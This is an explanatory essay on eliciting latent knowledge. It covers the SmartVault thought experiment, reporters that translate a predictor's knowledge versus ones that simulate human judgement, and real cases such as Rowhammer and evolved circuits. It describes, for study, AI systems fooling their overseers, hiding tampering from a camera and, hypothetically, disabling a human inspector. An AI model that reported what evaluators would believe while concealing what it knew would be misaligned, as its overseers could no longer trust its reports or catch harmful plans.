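# What an AI knows that people do not, and why training on human judgement cannot guarantee that it tells us

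## What does it mean for an AI to know something that people do not?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people who train it cannot observe or check. "Latent" means hidden from the people who ask. The problem is difficult because developers train such systems by rewarding answers they judge to be right, and the system may know more than its judges about some questions. ELK is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

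*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its present form. ARC, which works on the theory of alignment, described the core difficulty in its announcement as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report lists several related problems that researchers had posed over the preceding ten years. Christiano had also written a forerunner in 2020, "Inaccessible information", a post about getting machine learning systems to tell us about parts of the world that we cannot verify directly.

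### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues build their argument on a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that guards a single diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can, in the right combination, stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to combine the actuators, so they leave that to an AI system.

The main part of the system is a predictor, a model that has learned how the vault and its surroundings behave. From the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for action sequences whose forecast footage would earn a good rating. Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many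 are not, and for those the raters have little to go on besides the forecast footage.

A picture of a diamond on a pedestal is equally consistent with the diamond being there, a convincing fake in its place, or a camera replaying old footage. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues argue against relying on them, because extra sensors may fail against a system that makes sufficiently sophisticated plans, and because having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is an unhappy arrangement.

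Christiano and colleagues start instead from what the predictor must have computed. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a sequence of actions in which a thief carries the real one away. It could hardly get that right unless its computation represented the fake left in the diamond's place or the tampering with the camera. They therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter's answers are reliable, the raters can reject the plan when the answer is "no", without understanding how the theft works.

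The reporter has to learn from questions with labels, which are answers that the evaluator (the person, group or mechanism that judges the reporter during training) treats as correct. People cannot supply good labels for cases that baffle them, so the obvious first attempt is to label only easy cases. In these, a weak AI runs the actuators, and anyone who examines the footage and the actions can tell what happened, including any clumsy attempt to fool the camera. The developers hope that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will keep doing so when the plans become too intricate for people to follow. There is some reason for this hope, because the predictor already has to work out what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put the predictor's conclusions into words.

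### Two reporters on a three-node net

Whether to share that hope depends on what a reporter might be computing when it gives the right answers in training. Christiano and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it, and the net includes a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its parents. Multiplying these probabilities, one for each variable, gives the probability of any complete state of affairs.

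A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The net has three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond is in the room, whether someone has tampered with the camera so that it replays old footage, and whether the picture shows a diamond. Arrows run from "diamond" and from "tampering" to "picture". On any given night the diamond is in the room with probability 0.9, and someone has tampered with probability 0.05, independently of the diamond. The picture shows a diamond if there is one in the room or if there has been tampering. Then

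P(diamond, tampering, picture) = P(diamond) × P(tampering) × P(picture | diamond, tampering).

Going forwards through the net from causes to picture is easy, but inference, which means working backwards from the picture to its likely causes, can take a great deal of computation. Three yes-or-no variables allow only eight combinations, which one can list by hand, but n variables allow 2ⁿ, so a realistic reasoner has to approximate.

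The picture shows a diamond on 905 of 1,000 nights, and the diamond is really there on 900 of those. A person who uses this net and sees a diamond on the screen should therefore be 99.4% confident that it is safe. The predictor's net is far larger. It may contain only variables that record what is at each point in space, with none called "diamond". It also takes in the actions that led up to the picture and models their effects.

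A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms. Some function of the predictor's variables gives the value of each variable in the human net, and the direct translator applies that function. For the diamond, it would find the point in space where the diamond is and check whether that point lies inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country.

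A human simulator takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the rest of the video. It feeds these to the human net and answers with whatever a person would infer from them. Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in the human net with what the person should believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the person would believe.

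In the small example, if the predictor has worked out what happened, the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| What happened | Nights in 1,000 | Picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, no tampering | 855 | diamond | yes | yes |
| Diamond there, tampering | 45 | diamond | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, no tampering | 95 | empty pedestal | no | no |
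| Diamond gone, tampering | 5 | diamond | no | yes |

They disagree on five in a thousand ordinary nights, but that rate may not hold when the SmartVault searches for a plan. It chooses plans by how good the forecast picture looks, and a plan that ends with the diamond gone and the camera replaying old footage looks exactly as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. If the bad plans are easier to find, the search will tend to find them.

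Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not use a single tidy Bayes net. They expect a mixture of shortcuts, correlations and special-purpose models. They use the simplification because they want a training method that works however the predictor makes its predictions, and such a method must not fail on a simple predictor that could exist. That seems right, but it supports conclusions only about what could go wrong, not about how often it will.

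The "function of the predictor's variables" that the direct translator needs is vaguer. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify these functions in general, or even show that they must exist. The intuition is that both nets predict well because both somehow correspond to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human net. In the vault example, the correct translation is clear enough, which is all that a counterexample to a training method requires.

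### More data, better inference, other concepts

An AI system can be better informed than its owners in more than one way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines "latent" relative to whoever is making a decision. A variable is observable if the decision-maker has direct access to its value when deciding, and latent otherwise. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), "latent" means latent to whoever is asking the questions, whether or not the AI observes the variable.

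An AI may know something that people do not because it observes more. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and approximate position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It remained latent, or unobserved, until September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. An AI with sensors that its owners lack is in Galle's position, and its owners can in principle ask to see the sensor data.

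An AI can also know more than a person when both receive the same data, because it infers more from it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates by camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and streams both feeds to a human operator. The LiDAR readings are sets of points that the operator cannot interpret, but the drone's software may use them to make good guesses about the size and distance of the objects around it. The operator does understand size and distance, though, and might work them out from the same readings with enough time or a better display.

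The AI may also have concepts that people lack. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, a response to the 2020 post, describes a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately forecasts the positions many days ahead. If the network has learned something equivalent to gravitation, its owners have no word for it and don't know that there is anything to ask about. In the vault example, the equivalent is a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect that appears in no human model.

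The rest of this discussion is mainly about concepts that people lack, because better instruments or more time would not supply them. Friedl and colleagues set this case aside. In their formal treatment, they assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, which rules out ontology mismatch, where the AI's basic concepts do not line up with ours.

An AI with alien concepts could still tell us something useful. An owner who could never follow the physics of the memory fault still understands what it means for the diamond to be gone. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions of that sort, which people already understand and which have an unambiguous answer, and call the task narrow elicitation. The AI has to say correctly whether the diamond is gone, but it does not have to explain the physics.

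### Honesty and truthfulness

A statement is truthful if it is true and honest if the speaker believes it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who must rule on offside and depends on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee repeats their mistake, so his answer is honest but untrue because he has poor information. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he has convinced himself that someone has bribed them. He overrules a correct report because he thinks it is false, so he is also honest but wrong, this time because he has a poor model of the world.

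Their formal definition makes honesty a matter of best guesses. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

with both probabilities taken from the agent's own model, however mistaken that model is. A policy counts as honest only if all of its answers are. The last clause matters for the human simulator. On most nights it gives the same answer as the predictor's best guess, and by the definition each of those answers is honest. The policy fails because of the few nights on which the predictor has concluded that the diamond is gone and the answer is still "yes".

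The goal of ELK is honesty, since no training method can make a system report what it has not worked out. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owners, a direct translator is still working correctly when it answers that the diamond is safe. But if honesty is defined by best guesses, a predictor that puts the chance of theft at 49% can honestly answer "the diamond is safe", even though an owner would want to know about the risk. Friedl and colleagues note that one could instead ask for the agent's degree of confidence, which would require changing the definition. They chose flat assertions partly because current language models mostly make them.

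### When does a model know that its answer is wrong?

All of this depends on the word "know". Christiano and colleagues give a test for when a reporter's wrong answer should count against a training method, but they do not define the word. The test requires good grounds to say that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. They accept the ability to predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases involving the same words as a sign of understanding. They consider it the clearest sign of knowledge when a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

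The swapped diamond is an example of an AI knowing something that people do not. Suppose the system forecasts a picture of a diamond because its plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. If the system can predict how people use "diamond" and "still in the room", it understands the question. If a thief has quickly swapped the stone and run off with the original, the answer is plainly false. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with a thief who replaces the diamond atom by atom with fresh carbon over many years, where one could argue about whether a robbery has taken place at all, and they leave such borderline cases out. The system counts as knowing about the fake because its forecast depends on it. Without the fake, the same plan would have led to a picture of an empty pedestal.

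An appendix to their report gives a longer list of signs, which the authors offer as jointly strong evidence and not as necessary conditions:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples.
- The two candidate answers are very different.
- The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
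- The AI knows everything relevant about how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people could tell.
- The thing in question matters for the predictor's own training objective.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks it, and that tracking is part of why the AI predicts well.
- In this particular case, because of that same feature, the AI predicts better than it would have done if the reporter's answer had been the right one.

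Most of these criteria apply easily to the swapped diamond, but the last fits less well. If the fake is perfect, the picture is the same whether or not the real diamond is there, so it is hard to see how the forecast could have been worse had the diamond stayed. The criterion can still fit if we consider the whole chain of events, because a predictor that missed the exchange would have forecast the wrong picture for this plan. Christiano and colleagues' phrase "some kind of counterfactual" leaves room for that reading. But the difficulty shows how soon the criteria raise questions about exactly what the model's success depends on, and why they leave the final verdict to human judgement.

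### The objection that networks have no beliefs

A sceptic may reply that an AI's "knowledge" is only a metaphor. Neural networks transform numbers, and perhaps nothing in them should be called belief or knowledge, in which case there is nothing to elicit. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) offers one of the more careful versions of this doubt. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) It sets four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. Roughly, the state should be accurate, its verdicts should cohere with one another, it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein are entirely open to the possibility that nothing in language models meets them, and think that talk of beliefs would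 then probably not be very useful.

Herrmann and Levinstein think there is a real possibility that language models track the truth as a means to better prediction. They reject the cruder argument that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. What a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth as a by-product, at least in some domains some of the time.

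In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system depends on identifying its propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief or desire that are directed at a claim about the world. We need to know whether a network represents "the diamond is gone" as a fact, a goal or a supposition, not only that the claim occurs somewhere in the network. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute about minds by using generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can say this without deciding whether it is conscious.

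This justifies the vocabulary, but by a standard that even a thermostat meets, and nobody would say a thermostat knows more than it reports. The case of the swapped diamond is different because it combines the signs that Christiano and colleagues list, above all that the system predicts the consequences of the theft while denying that the theft happened. In answer to the sceptic, they concede that a debate about ELK could one day become a dispute over what a model really knows. But they argue that the training methods they consider fail too clearly for the definition to matter, and that a method good enough to make the question debatable would already be significant progress.

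I find no good reply to that for the thought experiment. It assumes a predictor whose variables register the theft, and we can see that a "yes" from the reporter contradicts them without a theory of belief. With an actual network, someone has to look inside to find out whether any state plays that role, and there Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply in full. Finding no belief-like states would not be reassuring, because a network without them might still find a plan that fools the camera.

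## How could a hardware effect that nobody understands fool the people watching?

A plan can put a false picture on the screen without doing anything that a person would recognise as tampering. In a one-sentence example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault's AI exploits an effect in transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent, through physical principles that people do not understand. They do not describe the steps in between, but with invented details, these might run as follows.

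The camera's computer stores each frame of video in memory, and elsewhere in the same memory it keeps a number that gives the location of the newest frame.

1. The plan runs the vault's fans, lights and door motors in a particular rhythm. Each command is one that the building carries out every day.
2. The rhythm disturbs the transistors in the memory chip, and a few digits of the stored number change.
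3. The computer now fetches an old frame, and goes on fetching it, so the screen shows a diamond on its pedestal.
4. A thief comes in through one of the doors that the routine has opened and takes the real diamond.

People approve the plan before any of this happens, because the forecast footage shows a diamond and the commands look harmless. The forecast is accurate only because the predictor's computation accounts for the changed digits. A predictor that had not learned the effect would have forecast an empty pedestal, and the search would have rejected the plan.

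Greater care would not help the rater. In the three-variable net from the vault example, a person who sees a diamond on the screen is 99.4% confident that it is there, and the remaining doubt comes entirely from tampering. Suppose she now checks the commands for every form of tampering she knows and finds none. The only way left for the screen to show a missing diamond is a random memory fault that happens to bring up old footage, and suppose she gives that one chance in a billion. The diamond is missing on one night in ten, so

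P(gone | picture, no known tampering) ≈ (0.1 × 10⁻⁹) / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in nine billion. Her check has made her more confident, and she is wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but her net has no arrow from the rhythm of the motors to the contents of the memory. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person who did hit on such a plan would probably have done so by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. A reporter that learned from her answers would therefore treat the fault as a freak accident too.

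The person watching cannot understand the hardware effect, but she can understand that the diamond is gone. When she looks at the screen, she assumes that the diamond is on the pedestal, that its light reaches the camera, and that the camera's data reach the screen. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish this ordinary chain of events from any other that would produce the same picture, such as one in which the data do not come from the camera. Once the ordinary chain is broken, the screen could show almost anything, and it shows a diamond only because someone or something has arranged it. The reporter only needs to tell her that the picture was not produced in the ordinary way.

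### Memory that changes when a program reads it

Real memory chips have a fault that resembles the middle of this story. The main memory in most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to open a row to read it and close it afterwards. Programmers rely on reads leaving all other data unchanged. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that ordinary commercial chips break this rule. Each read is an ordinary operation that does no damage by itself, but if a program reads the same address many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

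The fault was widespread by the time the researchers described it. According to *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the same work, they tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found errors in 110. The earliest faulty module dated from 2010, and all those from 2012 and 2013 were faulty. *Thunderhammer* (2025) attributes the trend to shrinking cells, which now sit so close together that they interfere with one another electrically. It also mentions a related effect, RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time.

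Flipped bits in a memory chip can compromise the security of a whole computer. eWeek reported that a team at Google flipped bits until a program could run from a protected region of memory that had blocked programs from running. The team used this to gain higher privileges on a test computer. They thought vendors may have seen the effect only as a reliability problem and assumed it was too difficult to exploit. In *RowHammer: A Retrospective*, Mutlu and Kim call the effect perhaps the first example of a circuit failure that caused a practical and widespread security problem for whole systems.

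Newer memory still has the problem. *GPUHammer* (2025) notes that the number of times a row must open before its neighbours lose bits has been falling. Manufacturers have added a defence that detects rows that open often and restores the charge in the rows beside them, but researchers have found ways round it on DDR4 memory and on some of its successor, DDR5. *GPUHammer* was also, by its own account, the first study to extend the work to the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI systems. It found only two flipped bits in each bank of memory on the card it tested, few enough for error-correcting memory to handle, since it repairs single flipped bits and detects pairs of them. Fourteen months later, *GPUThor* (2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, and concluded that error correction is not a secure defence.

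Rowhammer, a documented hardware effect, makes the vault example less strange. In Rowhammer, a harmless-looking sequence of operations changes the contents of memory through physics that the programmer's model leaves out. But people discovered it by looking for it, so it isn't evidence of whether an automatic search would find such an effect unprompted.

### Circuits that no engineer would have drawn

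Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had a computer program design a circuit by trial and selection on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

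Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each of the hundred cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. The program started from fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, fed the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and altering strings, favouring higher scorers as parents.

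An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or components outside the chip to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart, and Thompson writes that many people thought the task impossible. The best of the fifty random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though the last stray spikes didn't disappear until around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

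To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without making the circuit perform worse. That left 32 cells. Some of these had no chain of connections through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. In one case it performed much worse, although nothing used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The usual description of the chip as a set of logic gates includes neither effect.

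The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had developed. It worked perfectly across the 10°C temperature range of the run, but made errors when Thompson put a light bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Later measurements showed that all activity in the circuit stops while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could reproduce this. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention one possible explanation, parasitic capacitance, in which some part of the chip stores charge although nobody designed it to.

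Their own 2002 paper describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings at a steady frequency, in this case 25 kHz. The search could use ten transistors but no capacitors, which engineers would ordinarily use for the timing. Ten of its twenty runs succeeded, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The equipment sampled the output for two milliseconds, and over that time the signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation.

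The successful oscillators were hard to explain as well. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. When the researchers simulated a circuit with all the parasitic capacitance they expected, it did not oscillate. Some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The evolved radio is a small version of the vault's problem, because the measuring equipment registered success when what people wanted was missing. But neither of these searches had a model of physics from which a reporter could have read the answer. They tried designs on real hardware and kept those that scored well. The SmartVault's search instead scores forecasts, so it can select for a hidden effect only if the predictor has already learned to predict it.

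Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot reveal a truly new way of sensing the environment, because it contains only the interactions that the experimenter put into it. A predictor that learns from recordings of real hardware does not have this limit. It could learn an effect that nobody understands, because any effect that shows up in the recordings can help it predict them. The experiments with evolved circuits support one part of the argument about the vault, that a search can exploit physics outside its designers' model, but they give no example of a system that learned of such an effect and failed to report it.

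### Three grades of unknown fact

These cases differ in how far the hidden cause is from what people already know, and therefore in what it would take for a person to catch it.

| Grade of unknown fact | Example | What a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| People missed it but grasp it once someone shows them | Radio signals that passed for oscillation | A hint about where to look |
| Only specialists know of it | Rowhammer, for most owners of computers | The right specialist |
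| No human science contains it | The memory fault in the vault | A new discovery |

Software flaws usually belong in the top row. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, any of which a person could think of. A saboteur plans an attack using number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no sign of them. The observer misses the attack but would easily understand it if the saboteur explained it. The observer would have caught it with a list of all hundred weaknesses and the patience to check them.

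Whether Rowhammer could fool people depends on who is watching and when. Someone guarding a diamond in 2013 would not have suspected that reading a computer's memory could change its contents, and until Kim and colleagues published, few people outside the memory industry could have told them. But some people already understood how charge leaks between memory cells. The hard part was realising that this knowledge mattered for computer security, and then finding the people who had it.

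Thompson's circuit is harder to classify. Nobody has fully explained its timing, but the candidate explanations are ordinary electronics, such as parasitic capacitance, which engineers have long known about. They don't know exactly where in this chip the effect arises or how it measures the length of a pulse. The circuit doesn't belong in the bottom row, because filling that gap in their knowledge of one chip doesn't require a concept that science lacks.

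None of these real cases belongs to the third grade, and none involves an AI that had learned the hidden fact and kept silent about it. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists. The cases are few, and people could describe them only because they had noticed something odd and had the concepts to investigate it. An effect outside all of human science would be harder to notice and record. Documenting it properly would bring it into science, so people could only report afterwards that the machine had learned of it before they did.

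### Would more sensors be enough?

The evolved radio fooled the researchers only briefly, because they checked its output with an oscilloscope. This suggests that the vault's owners could guard against a false picture from one camera by installing ten cameras of different kinds and having some of them watch the others.

A simple calculation shows why adding sensors is attractive. Suppose that one in twenty of the plans that lose the diamond would fool any given sensor, and that the sensors fail independently. Five sensors would then all show a diamond for 0.05⁵ of these plans, or about three in ten million. A search through a billion of them would still turn up about 300 that look perfect. With ten sensors, the expected number falls to about 0.0001, and the owners could reasonably stop worrying.

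The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Sensors that share a type of memory chip also share its faults, and buying from different suppliers may not help. The 110 faulty modules that Kim and colleagues found came from three manufacturers. A search guided by a good predictor can also settle on plans that use a weakness all the sensors share, because it doesn't pick plans at random and the predictor may have learned of the weakness.

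An added instrument can also affect what it is meant to observe. In earlier experiments by Layzell, the oscilloscope he used to observe the circuits gave their current a path to ground. Some circuits came to depend on that path and stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. A sensible extra check can also become inadequate as attacks get stronger. Error correction on GPUs was effective against the attacks of 2025 but did not withstand a stronger one the following year.

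A person who walks into the vault and looks at the pedestal is a better check than another camera, because an effect on the cameras' memory chips would not change what she sees. Christiano and colleagues also consider sending a person, and they worry most that the SmartVault, probably acting with other AI systems, would incapacitate her and write her report itself. That would take a far more capable system than one that only runs the fans in an odd rhythm. For a weaker system, sending someone to look is an excellent precaution.

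Christiano and colleagues object that even where extra sensors do protect the diamond, they do so only because of how the particular system and sensors happen to match up. The owners could also refuse to use any AI whose plans they cannot follow, but the reply is that if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone is likely to deploy them despite the risk. These replies seem enough to reject the claim that sensors solve the problem in general. Only tests could settle how far sensors would protect a particular vault against a particular AI.

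### Is unknown physics far-fetched?

The vault example depends on an AI finding a physical effect that no physicist has described, in a memory chip that people designed. Christiano and colleagues find deep disagreements about physics useful for picturing how an AI's concepts might differ from ours, but they do not think such disagreements are very likely. If one did arise, they expect it would be a comparatively easy case, because scientists could work out how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones, perhaps more efficiently than training a neural network would. They worry far more about differences too messy for anyone to describe as a new layer of physics.

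Thompson's work suggests how an effect could be missing from every human model without breaking any known law. To design his circuit on paper, an engineer would have to consider the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it at every stage, which no one can do in practice. Engineers therefore divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts may affect one another, until they can understand the whole. These restrictions leave a large range of physical behaviour that nobody has examined. A search that ignores them can produce a circuit that relies on an unfamiliar effect from that range.

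Christiano and colleagues would keep the example even if nothing like it were likely to happen, because they want a training method that works in every possible case. They fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with no clear warning and no time to develop another. They also find it quicker to test ideas on paper, using simplified cases, than to build each one and wait for results.

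By that standard, the memory fault defeats any method that relies on people recognising every cause of a false picture. Real hardware provides only a little evidence about how often such a fault would occur. Hardware often behaves in ways its designers did not model, but most of the effects described here became understandable once someone had found them. Someone who expects human science to keep pace with AI can therefore accept the counterexample and still consider the practical danger small.

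## Why does training on human answers not teach the reporter to speak up?

To train the reporter to answer "no" when a plan has corrupted the camera, we can reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, but a person has to decide which answers are right. Christiano and colleagues argue, for several training methods, that a reporter could match every one of those decisions and still answer "yes" when a plan has fooled everyone.

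### A builder and a breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents the argument as a game. A builder proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker looks for a case in which each proposal would fail.

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the people each reason about the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method ought to produce in that case.
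4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself, and may demand more detail.

The breaker has to find another test case if the objection succeeds, and otherwise the builder has to find another method. Neither player writes out every detail, but each must be able to make a step more precise on request, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal when she expects she could formalise it.

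The breaker needs only one possible case, however unlikely, but the bad reporter must be something that a network might plausibly learn instead of the direct translator. Fitting the labels is not enough, since a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and says "banana" from then on would also have a perfect record in training. Christiano and colleagues leave such reporters aside because they expect ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from learning needlessly odd solutions, to deal with them.

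The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win if the breaker would need a counterexample not yet published to defeat it. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

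### Round one: people label the easy cases

The builder begins with the method from the vault example, in which people label only the easy cases, and hopes that training produces the direct translator. The breaker responds that it could produce the human simulator instead.

The breaker argues that the human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss, the number that measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. Training in this method uses only that comparison. Each label records what a person concluded from the footage and the actions. The human simulator computes exactly that, so it matches every label. The direct translator also matches every label, because the builder has kept only cases in which people are right.

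Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network's parameters little by little in whatever direction reduces the loss. Reporters that match the human answers perfectly all have the same loss, so gradient descent has no reason to move from one to another. The one it reaches depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the outcome as a choice made for inscrutable reasons or by the flip of a coin. The labels do leave the outcome open, but a training procedure may still have a strong and consistent bias towards one kind of reporter, and the main objection to the argument rests on that possibility.

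The two reporters disagree only where people are fooled, and the builder has left those cases out.

### Round two: the saboteur supplies the labels

The builder now needs correct labels for cases that fool an observer. The builder could have a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to deceive someone who is watching. The operator then labels the result herself, because she knows what she did.

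In the example of the hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator exploits number 9, and the observer, who checks only three others, concludes that the diamond is safe. An observer who checks three weaknesses at random will miss 97 such thefts in 100, and so will a reporter that imitates him. The operator labels the diamond "gone", so training now penalises the imitation. The direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has modelled the trick.

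This is progress for the builder, but the breaker can respond by describing a better simulator. The operator found her plan by thinking with human concepts, and the observer would have followed it if she had explained it. A reporter could use the same concepts but search much more thoroughly, checking all hundred weaknesses instead of three. Christiano and colleagues first imagine a reporter that draws every conclusion the human net allows. No real system could do that. For example, if an operator encrypted a message, an observer might need an exponentially long time to work out what it was. The breaker therefore settles for a best-effort human simulator, which reasons as well as it can within the human net, and better than any one person would.

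The operator's labels do not expose this reporter, as the following cases show.

| What happens | Operator's label | Direct translator | Imitation of the observer | Best-effort human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Theft using weakness 9, which the predictor has worked out | gone | gone | safe | gone |
| Theft that the predictor misses entirely | gone | safe | safe | safe |
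| Theft using the unknown memory fault | no deliberate examples | gone | safe | safe |

In the second row, the predictor could forecast a clean picture only by working out how weakness 9 affects the camera. A best-effort human simulator can find the weakness too, because the idea is within the human model. In the third row, the predictor has no knowledge of the theft for the direct translator to report, so both reporters make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues conclude that no remaining label favours the direct translator, though they note subtleties about how much computation the simulator would need. The breaker's counterexample now requires more computation, since a reporter that checks a hundred weaknesses does more work than one that checks three.

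The best-effort human simulator fails in the last row. It rules out every weakness a person could think of, but the memory fault depends on a fact missing from the human model, so the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If an operator used the memory fault during training, as the builder might hope, she would probably do so only by accident and be as surprised as the observer. Her labels were better than his because she had chosen her actions for their effect and knew what that effect was. She loses that advantage when the effect is an accident.

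Christiano and colleagues concede that coincidence is not really the most likely explanation. A sensible person who saw a plan succeed by such an unlikely fluke would start to doubt her understanding of the world. But the reporter will never have seen anything so improbable in training, so they think it could plausibly keep answering as though the operator were merely lucky. They add that the best explanation might be something worse, for instance that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

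If the operator inspected the vault after each attempt, she could correctly label even an accidental theft, and training would penalise the best-effort human simulator for missing it. But a reporter could then learn to predict what people will find when they look. Its answers would be good enough until a plan also deceived the people who look. ARC calls this kind of counterexample "get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder proposes, the breaker considers a model that chooses its answers to make that loss small. In one of ARC's counterexamples, no later action reveals the tampering, because a convincing simulation has replaced everything the cameras and actuators were connected to. This is a much stronger assumption than a single memory fault, and where it does not hold, inspection would improve the labels. So would teaching the labellers more science, up to limits that depend on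 what people can learn.

### What thirty wrong labels do

Both rounds assumed that people make no mistakes in the cases they label. Suppose all 10,000 labels are correct. The direct translator and the human simulator then both match every label, so we cannot use the labels to distinguish them.

Now suppose people were sometimes fooled. In the small net from the vault example, a missing diamond and a replayed picture coincide on five nights in a thousand, so 10,000 unfiltered nights would give about 50 wrong labels. The comparison below assumes that the labellers take some care and reduce that to 30.

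| | 10,000 correct labels | 9,970 correct, 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 errors | 30 errors |
| Human simulator | 0 errors | 0 errors |

Training counts the direct translator's answers as errors in the 30 cases where it is right and the labellers were fooled. The human simulator predicts the labellers' mistakes and gives the same answers, so it matches every label. It has this advantage only because the mistakes follow a pattern. If the labellers had pressed the wrong button at random 30 times, the human simulator could not have predicted those mistakes and would have had no advantage.

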